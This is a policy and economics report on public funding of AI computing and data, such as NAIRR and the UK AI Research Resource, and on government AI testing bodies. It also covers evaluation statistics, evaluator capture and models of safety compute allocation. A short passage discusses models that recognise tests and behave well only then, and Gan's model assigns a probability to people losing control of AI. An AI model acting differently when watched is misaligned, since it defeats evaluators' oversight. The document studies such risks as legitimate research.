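# Public Funding of AI Computing and Data, and Government Partnerships with Companies to Assess AI Risks

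## What governments fund and what they hope to learn

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) needs powerful computers and large collections of data, and a few big companies, rich universities and national laboratories hold most of both. In the 2020s the United States and the United Kingdom, among others, began to pay for computers and data that outside researchers could share. Both countries also set up public bodies to test AI models (programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules a person wrote), usually with the consent of the companies that make them. These programmes have many aims, from training students to competing economically with China. One is to learn how AI systems might do harm, including harm that their makers did not foresee.

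### Terms

Compute is the processing power used to train, run or test AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed to draw images on a screen. Public programmes usually allocate compute in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one chip running for one hour. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the main American programme, one partner in the programme pledged 100,000 GPU hours, enough to run a thousand chips for just over four days. The unit is rough because a new chip can do far more work in an hour than an old one.

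A dataset is a collection of text, images, measurements or records in a form that a computer can read. Developers train models on datasets, and testers use datasets to check what a model has learned.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. A tester might set a model 500 computer-hacking tasks and count how many it completes, or spend a week trying to talk it out of its safety rules. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British testing body, describes the body's evaluations as a way to understand a system better, with no pass or fail and no conditions for release. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by outsiders before the public can use a model.

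### What the money buys

Governments fund shared computers, shared data and bodies that test AI. The main American scheme for sharing computers is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which provides a single point of access to many systems that universities, federal laboratories and companies own and run. Its British counterpart, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), is a group of publicly funded supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol.

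Public programs often provide data along with computing power. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) reprints the legal definition of NAIRR, which calls for computers "co-located" with datasets that are ready for AI work. Large datasets are slow to move, and sensitive ones, such as health records, are safer if researchers use them where they are stored. The Department of Agriculture has offered NAIRR users its farm census, which has little direct bearing on harm from AI, while the Food and Drug Administration has offered test methods and datasets for checking medical AI, which bear directly on it.

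Governments pay their own staff at testing bodies to write and run evaluations. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the Commerce Department. Support for testing and computing overlaps a little, since the British government promised AISI priority access to the AIRR machines.

Governments do much of this through public-private partnerships, in which the state and companies each contribute money, machines, data, models or staff to a shared task. The most common form is the in-kind contribution, in which a company gives a research programme something other than money. OpenAI pledged NAIRR up to $1 million in credits for using its models in research on AI safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. Anthropic pledged access to its Claude model for ten researchers working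 on climate change. Only OpenAI's pledge was for the study of risk, so the donor's choice of topic matters as much as the size of the gift.

In another form of partnership a government and a company build a machine together. The state might supply the site and the electricity while the company supplies chips, and the two then divide the machine's time. The last form is the voluntary testing agreement, under which a company lets government staff examine its models. In May 2026 the American centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the public had not yet seen, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent agency.)

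### How the programmes began

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the US Congress ordered NSF and the White House science office to convene a task force on a shared National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). Its members, drawn equally from government, universities and private organisations, began work in June 2021 and delivered their plan on 24 January 2023 (White House, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report*, 2023). The plan would cost $2.6 billion over six years and included the option of a quick pilot. In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden gave NSF 90 days to start a pilot (Bates, *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*), and it opened in January 2024. The first call for proposals, with a deadline of 1 March, favoured work on "Safe, Secure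 and Trustworthy AI", and NSF (2024) told applicants in health, the environment and education that their proposals would have lower priority. The NAIRR Pilot instructions for that call listed five research aims, the first of which was testing and evaluating AI systems.

The testing bodies date from 2023, the same year as the task force's plan. The British government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce that April and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, on the second day of an international summit at Bletchley Park, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The Americans had announced their own AI Safety Institute at the same summit on 1 November, the date given in ANSI's *NIST Issues Call for Participants in New AI Safety Consortium* (2023). Both bodies dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security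 Institute in February. It now belongs to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, after a reorganisation that *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) set out in July 2026. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, though FedScoop judged that its main role had barely changed. Its present name fits an order of 29 September 2026 in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the order gives both terms the same meaning, so the change of name does not by itself mean there is a new class of system to test.

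### What officials hope to find

Officials have given two rather different reasons why this spending might turn up dangers that companies miss.

The NAIRR task force argued that wider access would bring in more people with different training and concerns, and so lead to "new ideas that would not otherwise materialize". It named auditing, testing and AI safety among the fields that would benefit. It is plausible that a nurse or a linguist with time on a large machine will try things that a company's own engineers would not. But the task force wrote before NAIRR existed, so its argument is a prediction. Trustworthy AI was also only one of the four goals it set, alongside innovation, a more diverse workforce and greater research capacity, so NAIRR could succeed by its own standards and still find very few harms.

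British ministers stressed that a state can see things others can't. They gave the new institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Evaluations that touch on national security require secret knowledge that only governments have. Companies had also promised the institute's forerunner early access to their systems, and civil servants do not answer to shareholders. The department observed that in 2023 most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. It also warned that its own evaluations might miss the full extent of what a system can do and could not by themselves ensure safety. More than a year later, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), a minister was still telling Parliament that the full extent of the risks was unknown.

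The American centre has a narrower brief. Its national security evaluations concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples. Staff may still be surprised by how much a model can do in these known areas of risk, but the brief gives them little reason to look for anything else, except in foreign models, which they are also meant to search for hidden malicious behaviour. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of AI risks, and does not mention surprise. Mission statements are weak evidence of what staff do day to day.

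### Unexpected harm

An unexpected harm is one whose kind, cause or size the developer had not foreseen when it decided to release or use a system. A harm still counts as unexpected if a professor had described the danger in a journal but nobody at the company had considered it. If the company's staff predicted the harm, wrote it down and released the model anyway, the harm was expected, even if it shocks the public, and more testing would not have prevented it. The definition includes use because a company can do damage with a model that it runs only on its own premises.

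The definition is hard to apply because it depends on what a company's staff foresaw. Outsiders usually can't see the company's internal files, so they mostly have to rely on what it published at the time.

In the mildest kind of surprise, the type of harm is familiar and only its size is unforeseen. For example, a company may know that its chatbot sometimes invents a drug dose. The error appeared once in 10,000 test questions, so the company expects about 100 bad answers per million. After release, patients ask mainly about a medicine that the test questions hardly covered, and for that medicine the error rate is one in 200, or 5,000 per million. Testers can catch this kind of problem by running an existing test on more questions and on different ones, and more compute directly helps them do this. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once when it occurs in one of every 100,000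 answers, a tester needs about 300,000 independent answers.

Risks are harder to foresee when they come from a new combination of known abilities. For example, a developer might test a model's ability to search public records and its ability to imitate a person's writing style, and find no great danger in either. A small firm could then use the model to collect overdue bills, and the model could look up a debtor's relatives and write to them in the debtor's voice, begging for money. To catch this before release, someone would have had to test the two abilities together, on a task that called for both. Forty abilities make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, so testers have to guess which combinations are worth testing.

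The hardest harm to anticipate is one that nobody has described. For example, most doctors in a region might let the same model draft their notes, and the model might tend to leave out one vague symptom. Each note would be acceptable on its own, but over two years the symptom would disappear from the region's records. A new disease could then spread unnoticed because people would have needed those records to spot it. No evaluation would have tested for this. If anything could find such a harm early, it would be open-ended study of how people use the system, or reports from people who notice something wrong. In its 2023 paper, the British department expected to study effects on society partly after release, using usage data and incident reports.

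### Four questions for any arrangement

A supercomputer, a dataset or a testing agreement helps with unexpected harms only if several steps in a row succeed, and any one step can fail even if the others go well.

The first NAIRR call made safety its top priority, but the 35 projects that won computing time that spring also covered many other subjects. NSF's director at the time, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said they included work on permafrost monitoring, medical imaging and farm pests, MeriTalk reported. Other projects dealt with the safety and security of language models. NSF now counts more than 600 research projects in all, but that total doesn't show how many of them studied risk.

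Even if the right people get access, they may not find anything that the developer's own tests missed. Doctoral students at the University of Utah used NAIRR to study one risk, that language models may become less reliable when they are compressed to cost less to run. Someone would have to compare their results with what the developers already knew to tell whether the students found anything new. An outside test that only confirms a company's figures discovers nothing new, but it is still useful because it gives other people grounds to trust those figures.

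A finding may lead a developer to delay or repair a model, a government to write a rule, or a hospital to buy a different product. The British institute disclaimed responsibility for release decisions from the start, so its findings take effect only when they persuade someone with the power to act.

The last question, and the hardest to answer, is how much of a result would not have occurred without the public money, which economists call its additionality. The Utah students might have borrowed a machine elsewhere. A company might have found the same flaw a week later without any help. Evaluators cannot observe what would have happened without the programme, so they need a comparison group, and the first NAIRR round happened to produce one. Panchanathan said that 50 projects had passed review, but only 35 received machine time, which left about 15 good proposals without it, at least for a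 while. Comparing what those teams went on to do with what the 35 did would be a fair start. The task force had wanted outsiders to judge NAIRR's performance and had budgeted $5 million a year to pay them.

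## Why companies may test too little, and what public money could change

Whether public money adds anything depends on what companies would do without it. Economists have a standard reason to expect that they would test too little, which is that a company may not bear all the harm its product causes. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might cause $500 million of harm. A $20 million test would cut the chance of that harm by 10 percentage points, because the developer would fix some of the problems it found. On average the test would prevent $50 million of harm, for a net gain to society of $30 million. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the test would save it an average of only $5 million, so it would not spend $20 million to run the test.

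The other nine-tenths of the harm is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker. The developer would run the test if its own share rose above 40%, since 40% of $50 million is the price of the test. So public money can be justified even if companies aren't reckless and bear some of the damage they do, as long as their share is smaller than the cost of the test divided by its benefit.

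### How much of the harm comes back to the company

The share varies greatly by type of harm. In the policy memo *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) expects companies to fix failures that hurt their own business, such as a chatbot that gives bad customer service or a self-driving car that crashes. Companies soon learn of these failures because customers complain or sue. Kraprayoon expects gaps elsewhere, such as in basic research into abilities that appear unpredictably as models grow, which costs a lot and earns little in the short run. Failures that arise when many AI agents (programs that act on their own) interact may also go unmanaged because nobody can say which company is liable.

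The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues more broadly that companies have less reason to spend on safety when a harm is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source. One of its examples is AI that helps people create sexual images of others without their consent. The victims may never have been the company's customers, in which case they cannot punish it by taking their business elsewhere.

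Many unexpected harms fit that description. In the earlier example of medical notes that leave out one symptom, patients would need years of records from many clinics to trace the damage to a model, and the developer might bear almost none of it. But a developer can also bear an unexpected harm directly, for instance if its model deletes its largest customer's files. Unexpected harms and externalities overlap only partly, so a programme that corrects the externality will not necessarily uncover unexpected harms.

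The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful competitor. If a month's delay costs the developer in the example $15 million in sales, the total cost of the test rises to $35 million, and the developer would have to bear more than 70% of the harm for testing to be worth the money. Most of that $15 million is not a loss to society, because the customers buy from another company.

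Competitors also get some of the benefit of a company's testing. Once a company publishes a method for detecting a failure, every other company can use it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes knowledge as non-rival, meaning that copying a dataset or a method leaves just as much for everyone else. But the machines that store it and the people who check and update it are limited, and someone has to pay for them. Each company would rather let another pay, which economists call free-riding. Suppose a new testing method costs $20 million to develop and is worth $5 million to each of ten companies. Together they would gain $50 million from it, yet none would pay for it alone. They could split the cost at $2 million each, without government involvement, if they could agree to do so and stop companies that didn't pay from using the method.

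### Liability, reputation and insurance

Courts, customers and insurers can all make a company bear more of the harm it causes, and if they made it bear enough, the economic case for a subsidy would disappear. A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would run the $20 million test without one. In practice, victims have to show which product hurt them, and in a negligence case they usually also have to show that a careful company would have foreseen the danger, which is hard when the harm surprised everyone. A small developer also cannot pay out more than it owns. If it has $100 million, it bears at most a fifth of a $500 million harm, and the test is worth no more than $10 million to it whatever the court decides. Liability can even discourage a company from looking for dangers, because if it finds one and releases the model anyway, its findings can be used against it in court.

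Damage to its customers' reputations can affect a developer even when nobody blames the developer itself. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies, not the developer, suffer the embarrassment and penalties. The developer still has some reason to invest in safety because the agencies will pay more for a safer model. But it has to decide how much to spend before it bargains with them over the price, and the agencies keep part of the gain. If a safer model were worth $12 million to the agencies, and bargaining gave the developer half of that, the developer would not spend $8 million to build one.

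In Tsoy's model, the agencies, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would be best for the profits of the whole trade, because an agency with lower accident costs takes business from the others. A legal minimum level of safety raises investment by both the developer and the agencies, although a strict one cuts profits and might drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy considers only everyday errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes. The developer may underinvest in reducing even these errors, which businesses notice and care about.

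An insurer that has promised to cover the $500 million has its own reason to want the test, and can require it or offer a lower premium to developers that run it. This works best for harms that have happened before, because insurers set their prices largely from past claims. If the insurer cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, it has to charge them the same, and a developer may then be less careful because the insurer will pay for the harm.

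### What more computing can find

Public money can change the developer's decision by making the test cheaper. If computing accounts for $16 million of the $20 million and the state supplies that computing, the developer pays $4 million to save $5 million, so it runs the test. The state can instead give the computing time to a university team with no stake in the release date. The value of either arrangement depends on what testers can find with the extra computing.

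For a failure that testers can recognise, simple probability gives the answer. Suppose a model fails in a proportion p of its answers. A single run goes well with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in each run, 3,000 runs have a 26% chance of showing it and 30,000 runs have about a 95% chance. For a failure with probability p per run, a tester needs roughly 3/p runs to reach 95%, so a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as much computing to find.

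The computing time needed depends mostly on how long each run lasts. If a run occupies one chip for two minutes, 30,000 runs take 1,000 GPU hours, a hundredth of the 100,000 hours that one partner pledged to NAIRR. If each run instead has an agent work on a task for eight hours, 30,000 runs take 240,000 GPU hours, more than twice the whole pledge. Testers also have to find the failures, of which there will be about three in 30,000 runs. If an automatic checker wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand, they have to pick out those three from thirty false alarms.

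The calculation holds only for the circumstances that the test creates. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 100 conversations that switch languages halfway through, and never in any other conversation. If one conversation in 100 switches, users meet the failure once in 10,000 conversations. A tester who runs 30,000 conversations entirely in English will not find it, and running 30 million would not help, because p is zero in those tests. The tester may even announce, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. A colleague who suspects that switching languages causes trouble needs only 300 conversations that switch to have a 95% chance of finding the failure. Those 300 conversations take about 1% of the computing that a tester would need for the same chance by copying ordinary use.

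Developers know about this problem. Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its assessment that the company may underestimate how hard it is to find misalignment that depends on context, and how often models recognise tests. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, repeating the test will not reveal what it does elsewhere.

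How much computing helps with unexpected harm therefore depends on how much of the harm someone can already describe. It helps most with a familiar failure such as the chatbot's invented drug doses. Testing new combinations of abilities takes far more computing. At 30,000 two-minute runs each, the 780 pairs in the earlier example would take 780,000 GPU hours, and the groups of three nearly 10 million. A large public machine could run the tests for the pairs, but someone would still have to write 780 tasks that each require both abilities. When nobody has described the harm, as with the medical notes, testers cannot tell a failure from a success. Money would probably do more good there if it paid for access to patient records and for people to study them.

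### Who should give up computing for safety

The companies that build the newest AI models control most of the computing for safety research on them, and that research competes with other uses. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a company should free up more computing for safety research by serving its customers less or by slowing capability research, the work of making models more powerful. Gan compares the effects on customers, who lose services immediately under the first option and wait longer for better models under the second.

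Gan's model has one company and a regulator that can see and enforce how the company divides its computing. At first the company gives 50% to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. At this split, it takes 18 months to get from an AI that can automate programming to one that outdoes top human experts, and the probability that people lose control of AI along the way is 75%. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and does not present it as an estimate. He repeats the analysis with 25%. The regulator tries to make loss of control as unlikely as possible, but it may not reduce the services customers would have had over the 18 months by more than 11.5%, or delay any milestone by more than a year.

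Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, and the danger in each later month falls in proportion to e^(−S). If H is the danger added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% probability means H is about 1.39, and halving H would lower the probability to 50%. Extra computing has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The gain is small partly because Gan assumes that half of the learning at the starting share would happen without dedicated computing, for example by studying models already in use.

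| How the company divides its computing | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting division | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers give up a fixed share | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers give up more at the start, then nothing | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Capability research gives up a fixed share | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

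The table shows that timing matters a lot. Knowledge that researchers gain early reduces risk in every later month, and customers lose less from an early cut because the company then has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them. With finer adjustments over time, customer funding alone lowers the probability to 51%. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers it by less than one additional percentage point.

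The last row of the table is the best fixed division only if customers could not use the research chips once the strongest model was finished. In that case a delay harms customers little, so the extra computing for safety should come from capability research. If customers could use the chips at once, each month of delay would deprive them of a large gain, and taking the extra computing from their present share would do less harm. In the main version, the better choice changes at the point where customers would have 63.5% of all computing after completion. Gan also finds that when more computing must be given up for safety, a larger share of it should come from capability research, because each further cut hurts customers more as they have less computing left.

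The answer changes again if capability research starts with more than about 64% of the computing, because taking a little from such a large share hardly slows it. Anthropic's stock-market listing documents suggest that at least 73% of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from this figure that extra computing for safety should come from capability research. That conclusion is shaky because the 73% also covers free users, internal use and some safety work, and Gan accepts that the research share could be below 64%.

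Gan's model assumes that the danger is already known and that safety research reduces it at a rate fitted to another group's judgement. The results therefore concern how to fund work on a known danger, and they help little with finding unknown ones. The model also leaves out public computing. If a state bought extra chips for safety researchers, customers and capability research would keep theirs, but taxpayers would pay, and Gan does not compare this with taking chips from customers or capability research.

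Gan writes that a regulator could not enforce such a division today because companies "do not yet keep the accounts an audit would need". An auditor would have to check how much computing went to each of the three uses and whether the safety work also made models more capable. Gan's evidence comes mainly from Anthropic, whose listing papers describe its compute as one pool, planned as a total without separate accounts for each workload. Other companies may keep better records. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord, promising to monitor their models and have independent auditors assess their controls, but the accord does not commit them to devote any amount of computing to safety.

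So far, the public has an estimate that about 6% of Anthropic's research compute went to safety in one week of July 2026. The company released it alongside *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes regular figures to make AI development more visible to outsiders. Gan points out that the estimate relies on best-effort labels for that single week. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic classed work that served safety and capability equally as capability work, so the real share could be higher. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also admits a weakness in measuring by compute, which is that some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

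In 2023, OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had already secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI. That figure is not directly comparable to the 6%, which is a share of one week's research. Neither number shows whether a company tests too little. To judge that, someone would have to estimate what one more hour of safety computing would find and compare it with what that hour would earn elsewhere.

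### Objections to public money

Cheap computing can make AI systems more powerful as well as safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race between developers, each of which buys computing and divides it between performance and safety. Safety gets harder to achieve as performance rises, and θ measures how much harder. The parameters α and β measure how strongly safety and performance, respectively, respond to computing. When the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β. For example, if α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. If a developer then doubles its computing for both purposes, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 16% when θ is 1.5 and rise by about 19% when θ is 0.5. Nobody has measured θ for real systems with any confidence.

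Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy for a single developer makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favoured one is free to be careful. But a small subsidy can raise the risk. Even subsidizing a developer somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals often raises the risk, and the subsidy reliably helps only when the difference in concern is large.

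These results are a good reason not to give cheap chips to companies in a race. They are a weaker argument against lending machines to university researchers for particular tests, since those researchers are not competing to release the strongest model. But safety work can itself advance capability. Gan found that knowing whether this happens would help a regulator most before setting a rule, more than knowing whether safety research is unusually unproductive.

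General subsidies can also be poor value commercially. The city of Beijing gives firms with large AI services 100 million yuan a year towards their computing. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models this kind of policy and finds that customers gain from better products, but that the gain can be smaller than the public spending. The calculation covers only customers' gains, so it would miss any benefit to other people from harm that extra testing prevented.

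Governments may also end up paying for tests that companies would have run anyway. If the developer in the $20 million example already bears 45% of the harm, testing saves it $22.5 million, so it would run the test without help. If the state still supplies $16 million of computing, the same test takes place and the developer is $16 million better off. Public money has replaced private money, which economists call crowding out, and the additionality (the extra testing the subsidy produces) is zero. Officials who cannot tell which developers need the subsidy will also pay those that don't. If they support ten developers and four would have tested regardless, the state spends $160 million and gets six extra tests, at about $27 million each. Those six prevent $300 million of harm, so the programme is still worth having, but an official who claimed credit for all ten tests would overstate its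 effect.

Crowding out matters less when nobody else would pay for the work. This is true of testing methods that every company could copy, and of Kraprayoon's examples of unexplained new abilities and failures among interacting agents. To get the most additional testing for its money, a government would fund this work first and leave the testing of customer-service chatbots to the companies that sell them.

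All these calculations depend on knowing the figures, and the developer usually knows far more than the state about its model's weak points and what a test would really cost. It could ask for $16 million of computing when $8 million would do, or steer officials towards tests it expects to pass. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe "systemic opacity" in the industry, with too little public information about training data, safety practices, testing before release and effects afterwards. They recommend that governments require companies to publish more, and that the law protect whistleblowers and outside testers so that others can check the companies' claims.

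The developer's advantage is smaller when the aim is to find a risk it has not thought of. A nurse or a fraud investigator may know much more than the developer about the setting where the harm would occur. They can do this work without knowing everything the developer knows, but they need to use the model, and they often need records of how other people use it, which only the developer may have.

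This dependence on access makes capture likely. Suppose a public testing body finds a serious flaw in a model that the developer lent it voluntarily. If it reports the flaw bluntly, it might lose access to the next five models, while a milder report would do it very little harm today. Staff can avoid offending the developer without lying. They can report an average where the worst case mattered, publish after the release, or leave an awkward subject off next year's list. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, name limited independence and perverse incentives among the problems of AI evaluation. They also observed that outside evaluators who worked with the leading developers seemed to study only extreme risks and neglect other large harms to society. Such a narrow focus makes surprises harder to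 find, but it doesn't prove capture, since the evaluators may have sincerely thought those risks the most urgent.

A partnership can pull public researchers towards a company's interests even if the company makes no threats. Kraprayoon proposes a consortium in which companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return, they would get early use of the results, full commercial rights and government-funded researchers working on their deployment problems. The offer might well persuade companies to join, but it would also have those researchers work on problems that, by Kraprayoon's own reasoning, companies have the most motive to solve themselves.

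Public money can reduce some of this dependence. A testing body with its own budget and computers relies less on the developer for credits and fees. If it had to publish every result by a fixed date, its staff would have less room to soften findings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want an international consortium to coordinate evaluations, though its members would include developers as well as evaluators. A central fund could also pay evaluators, an arrangement economists have tested with pollution auditors. Developers could then no longer reward lenient evaluators with further fees, but they could still withhold their next model unless the law required them to share it.

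## What public computing programmes provide and who gets it

NAIRR depends on companies for much of what it lends to researchers, so its donors partly decide what research it can support. Federal agencies mostly contribute machines and data they already have. The Department of Energy, for example, offered time on its Summit supercomputer. Companies and non-profit groups offer chips, cloud credits, software and staff time. According to NSF, the chip maker NVIDIA pledged $30 million, including $24 million of computing on its cloud service, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits for its cloud. NSF announced that Voltage Park, a smaller cloud company, later promised one million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips, equivalent to about 114 chips running for a year.

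The pledges that have a dollar value add up to about $57 million. OpenAI's credits for risk research make up a little under 2% of that, although researchers can also study risk with the general credits. Some pledges without a dollar value also support this work. IBM offered datasets and standard tests for AI safety, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered tools for checking autonomous systems. The $57 million probably overstates the donors' costs, because a company can value its credits at the price it charges customers.

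GPU time and credits for using a company's model support different kinds of risk research. With GPU time, a team can run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that make up the trained system. The team can also retrain the model, examine its internal workings or test it millions of times. Government-funded GPU time doesn't allow any of this with a closed model, which stays on its owner's computers. To study a closed model, researchers need the owner's permission and usually credits from the owner.

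Agencies and companies both provide a large share of the resources. Antypas (2025), in *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, counted 266 projects on agency resources and 172 on industry resources by the end of March 2025, with some projects using both. Antypas, who directed the NSF office in charge of shared computing, also reported that researchers were using 80% of what the partners had offered.

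### How a researcher gets time on NAIRR

Applying to the NAIRR Pilot takes much less work than applying for a typical research grant. According to the pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, researchers based in the United States could submit several requests under the 2024 rules, each no more than three pages long, excluding references. Each request included an estimate of the GPU hours needed. Applicants could name the machine they wanted or select "Choose for me".

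Reviewers considered whether the project needed the kind of advanced computers on offer, whether the team had experience with them, and how much computing and data the project would use. According to the NAIRR Pilot, a request that arrived by the 15th of a month usually got an answer by the end of the following month. Missing that deadline by a day therefore lengthened the usual wait from about six weeks to more than ten. If a good project needed more computing time than its chosen machine had left, staff moved it to another machine.

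The NAIRR Pilot expected projects to finish within six months and referred longer ones elsewhere. Each team had to send updates of about two paragraphs after one month and three months, followed by a final report. The programme posted each project's title, a short summary and the lead researcher's name online.

These rules suit researchers who already know what they want to test. A team that plans to run 30,000 two-minute conversations with a model can work out that it needs 1,000 GPU hours and can easily finish in six months. A team that wants to explore what might go wrong when hospitals use a model can't estimate its hours nearly as well, and it may need years. The short form and quick decision help such a team a little, since it can ask for a small amount first and apply again with a better estimate.

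By April 2025, researchers had made more than 600 requests and NAIRR had approved about 350 projects. That suggests an approval rate of at most 58%, though some requests may still have been awaiting a decision. NSF says the number of projects has since grown to more than 800. Other official counts differ because they include different people. For example, the San Diego Supercomputer Center's count of about 900 includes educators as well as research teams.

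In August 2025 NAIRR added a Deep Partnership track, which OpenMined's *Two Years In* describes as sustained, hands-on collaboration between a contributing organisation and a research team. (OpenMined, one of the contributors, makes software for studying private data without exposing it.) Working closely with a company's engineers could give researchers information they would never get from access to donated chips alone. It also makes them more dependent on that company, which matters if they want to publish unflattering findings about its product.

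### The operations centre and the budget

NSF has chosen a permanent manager for NAIRR. It awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, to run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025) had described the plan as $35 million a year for up to five years.

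The centre will build one website where researchers can find and request computers, data, models and software. Its staff will train and support users, collect complaints and suggestions through a user forum, and coordinate the agencies and companies that supply the resources. They will also move the useful parts of the pilot into the permanent programme. The award pays for coordination and support, so most of the computing must still come from elsewhere.

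Congress gave NAIRR $30 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the University of Colorado's summary of the final spending law. The Senate had proposed the same amount and the House $25 million, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* and *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (both 2025). The $30 million is about 7% of what the NAIRR task force's plan would have cost in an average year, about $433 million.

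NSF's budget documents do not support the claim that NAIRR's funding doubled in 2026. That would require funding of $15 million the year before, but neither *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the AI chapter of NSF's 2026 request, nor the AI chapter of its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) gives a separate sum for NAIRR. The number of NAIRR projects did more than double between April 2025 and September 2026.

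The administration wants to cut NSF's total AI spending by about a third, from the $965 million planned for 2025 to $655 million in 2027. NAIRR may escape the cut, because NSF promises in its 2027 request to take it beyond the pilot stage, but it would have to compete with AI research grants for a smaller total.

In August 2026 NSF announced $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, through which states, cities, universities, companies and charities will together give researchers and students access to computing. The hubs may be the better route for a local hospital or college that would never apply to a national programme. NSF says it is also contributing $75 million, and NVIDIA $77 million, to a separate project led by the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open AI models for science. These models could also help with risk research, because outsiders could examine the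 training data as well as the finished model.

NAIRR's stated purpose has also changed. Its first call gave priority to safety. The operations centre's deputy director, Ashley Atkins, now describes the centre as specifically aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Research on AI itself still has a place, since NSF lists "interpretability, security and trust" as one of NAIRR's four main goals. Interpretability is the study of how a model works inside. But researchers looking for unknown harms now have to compete with others who promise new medicines or materials.

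### A bill to make NAIRR permanent

Congress has still not established NAIRR in law. The programme began under an executive order that President Trump later revoked, but the pilot kept running. The CREATE AI Act would give NAIRR a legal basis so that a future administration could not simply close it, but Congress would still have to fund it each year.

Senator Todd Young and three colleagues from both parties introduced the current Senate version of the *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), S.4441, on 29 April 2026, according to the official congressional record. NSF would have a year after the bill became law to set up NAIRR, and an office inside NSF would prepare its budget and coordinate contributions, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker. The office could charge for access but also offer a free tier, BillTrack50 notes.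 The size of that free tier could matter a lot for safety research, because people looking for harms seldom have a product to sell.

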